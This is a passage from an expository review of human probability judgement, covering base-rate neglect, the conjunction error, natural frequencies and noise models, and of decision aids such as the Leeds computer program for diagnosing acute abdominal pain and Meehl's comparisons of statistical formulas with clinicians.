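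This answer suggests that the physicians did more than forget the base rate. Someone who ignored it and treated cancer and no cancer as equally likely would calculate 0.792 / (0.792 + 0.096), or 89%. The physicians' answer was closer to 79%, the share of cancers that the X-ray detects, and they said they had assumed that this was also the chance of cancer after a positive result. In the cab problem, both mistakes lead to 80%, so that answer doesn't show which mistake someone made. The difference matters for designing an aid because a program can supply a base rate that a doctor has forgotten, but someone still has to enter how often the test is positive in people with cancer. A doctor who confuses the two probabilities may enter the wrong number.

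People other than student volunteers make these errors too. Benjamin cites a study that found widespread base-rate neglect in a representative sample of 988 Germans, and another in which law students neglected base rates about as much as other undergraduates. People also neglected base rates in an experimental market with real money at stake, and did so more when they traded "stocks" than when the same problem concerned balls and urns.

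### Linda the bank teller

Resemblance can also lead people to break one of the simplest rules of coherence, that two things together cannot be more probable than either alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda as a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who was single, outspoken and deeply concerned with discrimination. In one group of 142 students, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Psychologists call this the conjunction error.

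Some critics blamed the error on the word "and", which can be ambiguous, or expected the error to disappear if people estimated how many women like Linda fitted each description. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues tested this with 1,032 participants by repeating an experiment that Kahneman had run with a critic, Ralph Hertwig, in 2001. The error appeared again for Linda, but not for a second character, James.

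Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, suggest that people often use a guess to summarise everything they believe about a question. Suppose that Germany has a 45% chance of winning the World Cup, France 40%, Brazil 10% and Italy 5%. "Germany or Italy" is more likely to be correct than "Germany", but it is a worse guess because it wrongly implies that Italy has a better chance than France. Similarly, "feminist bank teller" conveys more of what one believes about Linda than "bank teller" does. Four experiments supported their predictions about guessing in general. The application to Linda is more speculative, but it gives a designer a reason to ask people for a number or a bet, where only the chance of being right counts, rather than for the "most likely" description.

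### Can an experiment show that people are irrational?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that experiments of this kind could never show people to be irrational. He thought that a rule of reasoning could be justified only by what ordinary people find convincing when they reflect. A theory of people's basic ability to reason has to start from the same intuitions, so it cannot conflict with the justified rules. Similarly, linguists derive the rules of English from what native speakers accept, so a speaker can make a slip, but English speakers as a whole cannot be wrong about English. On this view, an experiment may reveal slips, a lack of mathematical education or a psychologist's use of the wrong rule, but not a fault in human reasoning itself.

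Cohen believed that psychologists had used the wrong rule for base rates. He imagined a patient who has either disease A or disease B, both fatal without treatment, and who cannot safely take both treatments. Disease A is 19 times as common. A test that is right for 80% of patients with either disease indicates B. Bayes's theorem gives A a probability of 19/23, or about 83%, but Cohen thought that the patient should take the treatment for B. He argued that the base rate might matter to a health administrator who wants good results over many cases, but that the patient cares only about his own case.

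This advice would lead most patients whose test indicates B to take the wrong treatment. Of every 2,000 people tested, 1,900 have A and 100 have B, and the test will indicate B for 380 of those with A and 80 of those with B. If all 460 follow Cohen's advice, 380 of them take the wrong treatment, compared with 80 if they all follow Bayes's theorem. Each patient cares only about his own case, but he still has a better chance of surviving if he uses the base rate, unless he knows something that sets him apart from the others.

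Cohen's general argument about intuition is harder to settle with an example, but it gives designers of corrective systems little reason to stop work. A tired doctor's slip can harm a patient as much as a basic fault in reasoning would, and calculators help even people who understand arithmetic.

### Which base rate, and whether to believe it

A more practical objection is that the experimenter's base rate may be the wrong one. The cab problem gives the colours of all the cabs in the city, but the relevant base rate covers only the cabs likely to have an accident at that place and time. If half the cabs on the road that night were Green, the correct answer would be 80%. Tversky and Kahneman tried a version in which 85% of the cab accidents involved Blue cabs, and people neglected the base rate far less. Their extra attention to it was partly justified, because the share of accidents is more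 relevant than the share of cabs.

But this cannot be the whole explanation. In another of Bar-Hillel's versions, the witness did not see the cab but heard an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue ones had. The base rate was still the share of cabs in the city, and the correct answer was still 41%, yet people largely stopped neglecting the base rate. If they had rejected the city's figures as irrelevant to accidents, they should have rejected them here too. Bar-Hillel's explanation, as Benjamin describes it, is that people rank information by how relevant it seems and give priority to whatever is most specific. A sighting of this particular cab seems more specific than a statistic about all cabs, but a statistic about intercoms does not.

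The witness's 80% is also open to question. Michael Birnbaum pointed out in 1983 that a witness who knows that most cabs are Blue may change what he is willing to call Green. Suppose that on the street he says "Green" only when he is unusually sure, and so says it for 43% of Green cabs and 3% of Blue ones. When he says "Green", he then has about a 70% chance of being right. The usual answer of 41% therefore assumes that the court's results still apply on the street.

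In the engineer and lawyer experiment, people also had reason to doubt that the descriptions were a random sample, as they were told, because Kahneman and Tversky had written them for the experiment. Ayton and Pascoe describe how Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) let people draw a slip of paper from an urn after seeing how many slips bore each profession. These people used the base rates properly, even for Dick, while others who only read that the descriptions were random neglected them as before. But the same researchers also asked people to predict the results of football matches from the half-time scores. Although this task is familiar, people made the opposite error, relying too much on their prior view of the teams and too little on the score.

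Ayton and Pascoe note that psychologists had already had a similar debate about conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs too little. In ordinary life, evidence is often redundant. Seeing one football supporter in a blue scarf helps to identify the visiting team, but seeing a second adds little. People who treat poker chips in an experiment the same way will revise their beliefs too little, even though the habit serves them well elsewhere. Benjamin replies that supporters of this kind of defence have little evidence of what everyday random processes are like. Some have explained one bias by assuming that real events tend to repeat, while others have explained another by assuming that they tend to alternate.

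### Counts in place of percentages

Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the so-called errors do not violate probability theory. On the frequency view, the question of how probable it is that Jack is an engineer has no correct answer. Ayton and Pascoe observe that nobody would then be able to say when a judgement about a single case is wrong. But one can still check many such judgements together. If a doctor gives each of 51 patients a 95% chance of having a disease, and only one of them has it, the doctor has made a serious mistake on any view of probability.

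The more useful side of Gigerenzer's argument concerns how people receive the numbers. He and Ulrich Hoffrage proposed in 1995 that people can reason well with natural frequencies, the counts one would get by observing a single group of people and sorting them. The Harvard question then looks like this:

- Of 1,000 people, 1 has the disease and tests positive.
- Of the 999 who do not have it, about 50 also test positive.
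- How many of the people who test positive have the disease?

The answer is 1 in 51. The counts already contain the base rate, because they include many more healthy people than sick ones, so the reader only has to divide the true positives by all the positives. Saying that 50 in every 1,000 healthy people and 1,000 in every 1,000 sick people test positive would not help, because those figures are percentages in another form and the reader would still have to bring in the base rate.

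Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students. The students' answers followed Bayes's theorem 16% of the time when the problems were stated in probabilities and 46% of the time when they were stated in natural frequencies. Ayton and Pascoe report an even larger effect from Cosmides and Tooby, who rewrote a disease-test problem in frequencies and got 92% correct answers. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) later combined two decades of experiments and found lower averages, about 4% correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. The change of format does help, but on these figures about three people in four still get the answer wrong.

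People also misuse counts. Ayton and Pascoe describe an experiment by William Estes in which people watched a long series of mini-polls between pairs of candidates. Some candidates won a smaller share of their contests than others but appeared more often, so they had more total wins. When one of them faced a candidate with a higher win rate but fewer wins, people predicted that the one with more wins would win. They remembered the counts well but failed to divide them by the number of contests.

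Suppose that a common warning sign appears 24 times and trouble follows 18 times, while a rare sign appears 8 times and trouble follows 6 times. Trouble follows each sign 75% of the time, but since about 1980 experimenters have found that people judge the more common of two equally good signs to be the stronger. In *Two base rates, two weights*, Shavit (2026) treats this error as a second kind of base-rate neglect. Shavit proposes that people may correct too little for how common the outcome is, how common the sign is, or both, and that an experiment could measure the two failings separately. Nobody has yet run that experiment. For a designer, the practical lesson is to show how often a sign appeared as well as how often trouble followed.

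Using natural frequencies does not remove the need for calculation. Someone has to turn a 5% false positive rate and a prevalence of one in 1,000 into about 50 false positives for every true positive, and this step applies the base rate. A doctor who has kept count of similar patients may already have the figures. Otherwise, whoever presents the problem in counts has done the harder part of the calculation and left the reader to do the division.

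### Sound judgement with noise

Two further theories accept that people's probabilities are inaccurate but attribute much of this to noise. In *Surprisingly Rational* (2014), Costello and Watts suppose that people estimate a probability by recalling past instances and counting those that fit. They misread each instance with a small probability d, so that some hits count as misses and some misses as hits. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is:

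(1 - 2d) × P + d

When d is 0.1, a true probability of 2% produces an average estimate of 11.6%, and a true probability of 98% produces an average estimate of 88.4%. Estimates move towards 50% even though the person is counting sensibly.

Costello and Watts tested this by asking people for the probabilities of A, of B, of "A and B" and of "A or B", where A and B were events such as kinds of weather. Under the rules of probability, the sum of the first two minus the sum of the last two must be zero. Noise will move any one person's result away from zero, but in the theory the errors cancel on average, because d is added twice and subtracted twice. The averages were close to zero, even though the same people often made conjunction errors.

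Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suppose that people imagine a small number of cases, N, and count the number of hits, S. Because they know that a small sample is unreliable, they moderate the result:

estimate = (S + k) / (N + 2k)

If N is 5 and k is 1, five hits out of five give an estimate of 6/7, or 86%, rather than the 100% that the raw count would give. The average estimates follow Costello and Watts's formula, with d equal to k / (N + 2k). But here the shift towards the middle is a reasonable precaution, and it should shrink if people have time to imagine more cases.

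If either theory is right, a designer could average several estimates to remove the scatter, but would also have to estimate d and reverse the formula to correct the shift towards the middle.

Noise is a poor explanation of the classic word problems, though. Random error should scatter answers around a central value, but in the Harvard study 27 of 60 people gave the same wrong answer. The average of all 60 answers was about 56%, far above the correct answer of 2%. The simplest form of the theory also fits the Linda results poorly. If both judgements are equally noisy, people should rate "bank teller" as more probable at least half the time, but only 15% of the students did. Costello and Watts therefore assume that people make more random errors when they judge combinations.

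### How people can be both too cautious and too bold

Base-rate neglect looks like the opposite of conservatism, because neglecting the prior makes beliefs move too far from it. Benjamin shows how both can occur together, using a formula that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^a × (prior odds)^b

Bayes's theorem is the case in which a, the weight given to the evidence, and b, the weight given to the base rate, both equal 1. People underweight the evidence if a is below 1, which is called conservatism, and underweight the base rate if b is below 1. The same person can do both. Benjamin estimates b at 0.60 from experiments with bags and urns, and at 0.43 from the ones that paid people for accuracy. He finds that a is usually below 1 as well.

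When the prior odds are 1, as in Edwards's 70/30 problem, base-rate neglect cannot show up, because 1 raised to any power is 1. It did appear in one of Phillips and Edwards's experiments, as Benjamin notes, but researchers at the time largely ignored it. The table below applies the formula to three problems, with b at 0.6 and, for illustration, a at 0.5.

| Problem | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Correct answer | Answer with a = 0.5 and b = 0.6 |
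|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight red chips and four blue | 1:1 | about 30 | 97% | 84% |
| The Green cab | 15:85 | 4 | 41% | 41% |
| The Harvard disease test | 1:999 | 20 | 2% | 7% |

The same person is too cautious about the chips and too ready to believe in the disease. In the cab problem these two errors cancel, so the person gets the right answer despite making both. The table also shows that the formula leaves much unexplained, since it gives 7% for the disease test, where the most common answer was 95%. People who read word problems must often be neglecting the base rate completely or confusing two probabilities, while people who watch chips being drawn only give it too little weight.

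People's errors also depend on the strength of the evidence. Benjamin describes an experiment by Griffin and Tversky (1992) in which people saw the results of 12 draws and judged which of two sources they came from. When the sources produced hits 60% and 25% of the time, seven hits justified a probability of 95% for the first source, but the median answer was 60%. When the rates were 60% and 50%, ten hits justified 80%, and the median answer was 85%. People underreacted to the strong evidence and overreacted slightly to the weak evidence, as Phillips and Edwards's subjects did with bags of chips.

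Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) found this pattern in abstract and more realistic experiments, and in betting and financial markets. They suggest that people know which way to revise a belief but are unsure how far, so they revise it by a moderate amount however strong the evidence is. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) develops a related theory, in which people do not fully trust the stated strength of the evidence and combine it with their own expectation of that strength. Evidence weaker than expected then leads to base-rate neglect on average, while evidence stronger than expected leads people to favour whatever already seemed more likely. Under this theory, people always underreact if they expect all evidence to be worthless and always overreact if they expect it to be conclusive.

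Most of these results are averages over many people. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, measured both errors in each individual. They showed people a picture of a bag of red and blue chips and asked them to draw a histogram showing how probable they thought each proportion of red was. People then saw four red chips and one blue, and drew another histogram. The whole histogram matters because two people with the same average estimate can be right to reach different estimates after seeing the same chips. Suppose both expect a third of the chips to be red, but one thinks the bag is either nearly all red or nearly all blue, and the other thinks it is fairly mixed. After seeing one red chip, the first person should expect about 70% red and the second 43%.

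In the first experiment, most people ignored their own starting histogram completely or almost completely, and they were also moderately conservative about the chips. Howe and colleagues found no apparent link between neglecting base rates and being conservative. In two later experiments they gave people the prior explicitly, and the neglect became weaker. This is good news for designers, but it also casts doubt on the first result, because people may never have believed the histograms they drew at a researcher's request.

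Averages can also hide people who do not react to evidence at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of how people revise their expectations of an AI system's accuracy, treats the decision to change a belief separately from the size of the change. If half of a group never update and the other half update perfectly, the group will look moderately conservative on average, although no individual is moderately conservative. A formula that made everyone's answers more extreme would push the second half's answers too far and do little for the first half.

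### Compute, redisplay or average

Ayton and Pascoe asked what the dispute means for people who build decision support systems. A designer should replace the judgement, change the question or collect more judgements, depending on which explanation of the error is right.

The case for having a program compute the answer is strongest when, as in the disease test, the relevant figures are known but people combine them badly. Training is a weaker remedy. Benjamin cites a review and two experiments which found that base-rate neglect persists even after extensive practice with explicit feedback. But the program needs the right base rate, and the dispute over the cab problem shows that this choice can reverse the answer. The witness is probably wrong if the base rate comes from the whole city, but probably right if it comes from a night shift in which half the cabs are Green. Bayes' theorem doesn't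 determine which population to use, so a good program would tell its users which population its base rate describes and let them correct it.

Presenting the problem in counts is useful when people have to understand the answer or explain it to someone else, and it does not require anyone to trust a program. But most people still make mistakes with natural frequencies, so a designer has good reason to show the result along with the counts. A doctor would then see "1 in 51" next to the one true positive and the 50 false ones.

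Averaging suits rough estimates from memory, where errors are partly random. It does not correct a mistake that many people share. A designer can often tell which situation applies by looking at the spread of answers before combining them.

Ayton and Pascoe favoured changing the question. They noted that Gigerenzer and Kahneman, despite their quarrel, gave similar practical advice, to treat a case as one of many similar cases. Kahneman called this taking the outside view. In one survey, more than 80% of entrepreneurs put their chance of success at 70% or better, though as few as 33% of new businesses survive. An aid that first asked them how many businesses like theirs survive would give them a better starting point. Ayton and Pascoe also cite an experiment in which forecasters improved when they received reports on their overall accuracy, but hardly at all when they learned only how each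 event turned out.

They concluded that designers should regard human judgement as a valuable resource and explore ways of representing uncertainty other than probability. Their optimism rested partly on the 92% success rate with frequencies, which later experiments did not reproduce. They also recognised that the advice to use similar cases has a limit, because some events, such as a particular invasion, have no obvious class of similar events. For these they mention scenario planning, in which managers look for a strategy that would work in several plausible futures, without assigning probabilities to them. This avoids asking people for numbers that they judge badly, but a manager who must choose which future to protect against still needs some idea of which is more likely.

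## Diagnosing abdominal pain in Leeds, and the wider record of formulas against clinicians

In the cab and disease-test problems, people had all the figures and only needed to combine them. A doctor examining someone with sudden abdominal pain has no such figures, but an operation often reveals the cause within hours, so researchers can count how often the doctor was right. In 1971 Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, and his colleagues compared doctors with a computer program in this way. Their work tests whether people judge the parts of a problem better than the whole, and whether an answer assembled from the parts is more accurate.

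### The simple Bayes model

A program that applies Bayes's theorem to several diseases and dozens of findings has to simplify. The Leeds team used the simple Bayes model, which assumes that the patient has exactly one of the diseases on a list. The probability of disease D, given findings F1 to Fn, is then:

P(D | F1, ..., Fn) = P(D) × P(F1, ..., Fn | D) / S

Here S is the sum of P(D) × P(F1, ..., Fn | D) over every disease on the list. Dividing by S makes the probabilities of the diseases add up to 1.

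The difficult term is P(F1, ..., Fn | D), the share of patients with disease D who have exactly this set of findings. Thirty yes-or-no findings can combine in more than a billion ways, and no hospital has enough patients to count them all. The model therefore treats the findings as conditionally independent given the disease, as Edwards's PIP did with its reports, and multiplies their separate probabilities:

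P(F1, ..., Fn | D) = P(F1 | D) × ... × P(Fn | D)

Seven diseases and 30 findings now require only 210 of these probabilities and seven base rates, which a hospital can count from its records.

This invented example has two diseases and two findings. Pain is "non-specific" when doctors find no cause that needs surgery. Rebound tenderness is pain felt when the doctor suddenly stops pressing on the abdomen.

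| | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 40% | 60% |
| Pain has moved to the lower right | 70% | 20% |
| Rebound tenderness | 60% | 20% |

For a patient with both findings, the product for appendicitis is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.168, and the product for non-specific pain is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. The probability of appendicitis is 0.168 / (0.168 + 0.024), or about 88%. If the pain has moved but there is no rebound tenderness, the products are 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.112 and 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.096, so the absence of tenderness lowers the probability to 54%.

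Real findings are seldom independent. Suppose that among patients with non-specific pain, half of those whose pain has moved also have rebound tenderness, instead of the 20% the model assumes. The second product becomes 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06, and the correct probability for a patient with both findings is 74%. The model still ranks the right disease first but is too confident. Trials that count only how often the top diagnosis is right can therefore miss a serious fault in calibration. The builders of Pathfinder later found a way to relax the independence assumption.

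### The trial at Leeds General Infirmary

Before the trial, de Dombal's team checked whether doctors agreed about the findings. Hasman recounts in a 1999 commentary, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, that clinicians interpreted some items quite differently. The team dropped those items and wrote accurate definitions for the rest. It took the probabilities from the records of real patients.

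Over 11 months in 1971, the researchers followed 304 emergency patients whose abdominal pain had begun within the previous week. The registrar, a surgeon partway through specialist training, examined each patient. The researchers entered the registrar's findings into the program but did not show the clinical team the result. About half of the patients (149) turned out to have non-specific pain, and 85 had appendicitis. Most of the rest had one of five other conditions on the program's list, such as an inflamed gall bladder or a perforated ulcer.

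The program gave the highest probability to the right disease in 279 cases (91.8%). The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 242 (79.6%). Registrars were right in 77.0% of cases, and house surgeons, the most junior doctors on the ward, were right in 72.2% of the 266 they diagnosed. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the program, because the senior clinician often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The researchers also counted as program failures two patients for whom the doctors could not agree what data to enter, and eight whose diseases were not on the program's list.

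The senior clinicians made more errors than the program in both directions, which caution cannot explain. They diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients who had only non-specific pain, compared with 6 for the program, and missed 10 of the 85 real cases, compared with 1. A burst appendix can kill, so a cautious surgeon may sensibly act on a modest probability of appendicitis and accept some false alarms, but should then miss fewer real cases. Because of these errors, surgeons performed more than 20 operations that found nothing in need of surgery, and six patients with appendicitis waited over eight hours before anyone decided to operate.

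The trial took place in one surgical unit, and the people who built the program also tested it. The final diagnosis of non-specific pain was less certain than the others, since some of these patients got better and went home. Even so, the program's diagnoses were much more accurate than the doctors', though both were based on the same examination.

### Replacing the counts with clinicians' estimates

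The program had two advantages over the doctors. It combined the evidence by a fixed rule, and it used past records of how common each finding was in each disease. In a companion study, also published in 1972, Leaper and colleagues separated the two by running the program with clinicians' estimates of the probabilities instead of the figures from the records. Some researchers at the time hoped that such estimates would make large surveys of patients unnecessary. According to Hasman, the program performed significantly worse with the estimates, and the Leeds team concluded that they still needed the surveys.

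Both versions used the same formula, so the loss must have come from the clinicians' numbers. These surgeons saw such patients every week and could recognise the findings well enough for the program to work, but they were worse at estimating how often each finding occurred. The premise that people judge the parts better than the whole therefore held for their observations but not for the frequencies used to weight them.

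In the invented example, a surgeon who remembers textbook cases best might estimate that 90% of patients with appendicitis have each of the two findings, when the true figures are 70% and 60%. A patient with neither finding would then appear to have a 1% chance of appendicitis, when the true chance is 11%. A program using the surgeon's estimates would almost rule out appendicitis in patients who have it without the typical findings.

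More recent surveys, which asked for the probability of a disease rather than of a finding, have also found that doctors estimate probabilities poorly. *Estimating disease likelihood*, a commentary in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, discusses a study of clinicians who read three case descriptions. Only slightly more than half came within 20 percentage points of the reference answer for angina and for stroke, and fewer than one in ten did for a blood clot in a deep vein. Most of the errors were overestimates. According to the commentary, however, each "correct" answer was really the middle of a range, and any figure in the range would probably have led to the same treatment. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports a similar tendency to overestimate among 414 doctors in Istanbul.

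The Leeds result supports Edwards's advice to build systems from counts of past cases, rather than expert opinion, wherever such counts exist. Where there are none, a program might lose less accuracy if clinicians estimate likelihood ratios, which Edwards's team had found easier to judge.

### Eight hospitals and 16,737 patients

A program that does well in the hospital that created it may not help junior doctors elsewhere. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tested the Leeds program in eight British centres with more than 250 doctors. De Dombal was again among the researchers. The program now ran on desktop computers and drew on records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries. The researchers compared 4,075 patients seen before the hospitals received it with 12,662 seen after.

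| | Baseline | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix already perforated at operation | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Operations that found nothing needing surgery, per year | 313 | 174 |
| Errors that delayed vital surgery or endangered life | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34), but the other improvements were too large to be explained that way. The researchers counted a missing diagnosis as an error, so some of the gain in the accuracy of first diagnoses came from doctors writing down a diagnosis where they would previously have written none. Firm but wrong diagnoses also fell, from 44.0% to 31.3%.

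Accuracy is also a weak measure here because so many patients had the same diagnosis. At three of the hospitals, patients came in through the accident and emergency department, and about 64% of them in the test period had non-specific pain. A doctor at one of these hospitals who gave every patient that diagnosis would have been right about as often as the doctors who used the system, but would have sent home everyone with appendicitis. The figures for perforated appendices and unnecessary operations are better evidence, because doctors could easily have reduced one by increasing the other, and both fell.

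The program itself was much less accurate than it had been in 1971. It gave the highest probability to the right disease in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases in which doctors used it and the researchers knew the outcome. The figure rises to just over 70% if it includes patients whom doctors didn't enter because the diagnosis seemed too obvious. Adams and colleagues point out that registrars collected the data in the original study, while less experienced doctors collected it in theirs. Hasman adds that doctors in different places used the same terms differently, so the same recorded finding had different probabilities in different hospitals. Base rates also differed between hospitals because local doctors referred different mixtures of patients to them.

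The program was slightly more accurate than the first doctor to see the patient, but less accurate than the surgical team after the team had done its investigations. The researchers recommended it for inexperienced doctors but did not regard it as a substitute for a consultant's opinion.

### The paper form and the computer

Doctors who used the system also filled in a structured form that listed what to ask and examine, and some received reports on how accurate their diagnoses had been. In four of the centres, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors into groups to separate the effects of the forms, the computer and the reports. Forms alone raised the accuracy of the first diagnosis from 45.7% to 56.7%. Adding the computer raised it to 64.8%. With all three, doctors averaged at least 68% in every hospital. In a statistical analysis, the forms and the computer accounted for about equal shares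 of the improvement.

A form can help without any calculation because it makes doctors collect the same information each time and reminds them to ask questions they might otherwise skip, such as whether the pain has moved. In a smaller British comparison published in 1987, junior doctors' accuracy rose from 51% to 69% when they used structured history forms, a larger effect than Adams's team had found.

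Graham Sutton thought that none of the improvement in the earlier trials came from the computer. In his review of them, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), he criticised poor designs and selective reporting, and attributed much of the improvement to the forms and some of it to the reports doctors received. He then tested a Bayes program on 6,962 cases in three Scottish hospitals. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989) reports that the program was right in 48 to 59% of cases, an amended version in 56 to 62%, and the clinicians in 65%. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes's formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

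His figures don't fully support that conclusion. A program that is less accurate than a doctor may still help if it makes the doctor reconsider the right cases, and the groups in the multicentre trial did better with forms and a computer than with forms alone. De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991), in *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care in patients with acute abdominal pain?*, found the same advantage over forms alone in a study of 12,506 patients at two hospitals. They also found that doctors who used the forms and a computer-based teaching package did at least as well as those who received the program's probabilities for each patient. The Leeds records were evidently useful, but doctors could learn much of what was in them before seeing a patient. These results support the use of Bayes's theorem at the bedside less strongly than the 1971 trial had seemed to.

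### Why hospitals did not keep it

Decision tools for acute abdominal pain have been well studied, but hospitals have not always kept using them. Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, found 32 studies of such tools. Seven health districts in north-west England introduced the Leeds system on trial in 1987, but only two were still using it routinely a year later. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, interviewed the people involved and found that consultants had not supported it, junior doctors disliked it, and the hospitals had provided too little clerical help.

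Hasman notes that the desktop version took about five minutes per patient. A doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day would spend 75 to 100 minutes using it, all for a single complaint that the doctor usually feels able to diagnose anyway. Hasman describes a study of another decision aid, in which junior doctors treating fractures were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses but right less than 60% of the time. Doctors who feel that sure see no reason to consult a program, so those who most need correcting may be the least likely to use one. Hasman thought hospitals would use such programs widely only if they took their data directly from the patient's electronic record.

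The team also could not make the program more worthwhile by adding diseases, because performance fell when they extended it to gynaecological disorders and indigestion. Liu, Wyatt and Altman (2006), in *Decision tools in health care*, argue more generally that trials can show that a tool works but rarely bring it into use by themselves.

According to *Machine learning based prediction models for analyzing risk factors in patients with acute abdominal pain*, doctors now agree on the use of CT and ultrasound for these patients. When a scan shows an inflamed appendix, a calculation from symptoms adds less to the diagnosis. Prediction models exist for appendicitis and several other abdominal diseases, but there is still no standard one for acute abdominal pain as a whole.

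### Meehl's comparison and its successors

The 1971 result fitted a pattern that the American psychologist Paul Meehl had described in a 1954 book. Meehl collected about twenty studies that compared clinicians with statistical formulas. The clinicians and the formulas used the same information about a person to predict the same thing, such as whether a patient had schizophrenia. Most of the formulas were linear models, which multiply each item of information by a weight and add the results. In every study the formula was more accurate than the clinicians or about equally accurate.

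Formulas have usually matched or beaten clinicians, but Ayton and Pascoe go too far in writing that all the later comparisons confirmed the formulas' superiority. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies from medicine, psychology and other fields. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest there was little difference. The clinicians' experience made no clear difference to the result, and they did relatively worse when they had information from an interview.

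A formula that only matches clinicians is still useful, because it can be cheaper than an expert and is available at any hour. But the comparison covers only the last step of a diagnosis. Someone first has to decide what to measure and examine the patient, and in most of these studies people did both.

### Why consistency helps

Doctors given the same chest X-ray often disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier reading. A formula gives the same answer to the same data every time. To see how much this can be worth, suppose that a judge's rating J has a systematic part M, which weighs the evidence in the same way for every case, and an erratic part e, which comes from fatigue, mood or distraction:

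J = M + e

Researchers usually measure accuracy by the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 for no linear relation and 1 for a perfect one. If e is unrelated both to M and to the outcome, then:

accuracy of J = accuracy of M × correlation between J and M

If M has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and the judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with M, the ratings have a correlation of only 0.4 with the outcome. Anyone who could extract M and apply it without the noise would predict the outcome better than the judge, using only the judge's own way of weighing the evidence.

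In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg analysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had used personality-test scores to classify 861 psychiatric patients as psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a linear formula that reproduced that person's judgements as closely as possible. He did not use the true diagnoses to fit the formulas, but they were on average slightly more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. This gain depends on the part of the judgements that the formula leaves out being mostly noise. If a psychologist also noticed meaningful patterns that a weighted sum cannot express, the formula would discard those along with the noise.

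Robyn Dawes went further in a 1979 paper and asked whether the weights mattered much. He put each item of information on the same scale, counted it for or against the outcome according to its known direction, and added the results with equal weights. The table gives the correlations with the true outcome for Goldberg's patients and for a study in which graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades.

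| | Judges | Models of the judges | Equal weights | Best-fitting formula, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Equal weights beat the judges and the models of the judges in both studies. For the grades, they also beat a formula fitted to real outcomes, because fitting to a limited sample partly captures chance patterns in that sample. The choice of weights often makes little difference when the measures are correlated. If two measures have a correlation of 0.5, a score that weights one of them three times as heavily as the other has a correlation of 0.96 with a score that weights them equally. In such tasks the expert contributes by knowing which measures matter and in which direction.

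This seems to conflict with the companion study at Leeds, where inexact numbers did significant damage. The simple Bayes model is itself a weighted sum, since taking logarithms turns its multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio of F1 + ... + log likelihood ratio of Fn

But the Leeds program had a harder task than Dawes's formulas. Equal weights can rank people from most to least likely to succeed. The program had to choose among seven diseases, some rare, and a finding that favours one disease over a second may count against a third. It also had to give a probability, which depends on the size of the weights as well as their direction. Rough weights are therefore safer for ranking people on a single scale than for telling a doctor how likely a disease is.

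### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave a famous example of what a formula can miss. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would ignore the formula, which does not include broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data. A clinician may know something equally decisive about a patient.

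The objection is correct about that evening, and any good aid should let its user override it. Whether overriding improves accuracy over many cases depends on how well people recognise real exceptions. Suppose a formula gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and two of its 20 errors are due to broken legs. A clinician who overrides it only in those two cases gets 82 right. If the clinician also overrides it in 18 other cases, picked no better than at random, about 15 right answers become wrong and about 3 wrong answers become right, which leaves about 70 right. In 1989 Dawes, Meehl and David Faust reviewed the evidence and argued that clinicians who are free to override a formula tend to see too many exceptions.

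Eight of the 304 patients in the first Leeds trial were broken-leg cases. They had conditions outside the program's list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, so the program was bound to misdiagnose them. The senior clinicians, who could consider any disease, got one of the eight right. Eight patients are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a surgeon who opens the abdomen for the wrong reason may still find and treat the right disease. But on this evidence, being able to consider any disease improved accuracy much less than the program's better handling of the common ones.

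### Recent comparisons with image-reading programs

Researchers still test models against clinicians. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making in oncology* reviewed 56 studies of cancer models, 40 of which judged a model's usefulness by comparing it with clinicians, with an average of 12 clinicians per model. Many of these models work from images, whereas Meehl's formulas needed a person to turn the case into numbers first.

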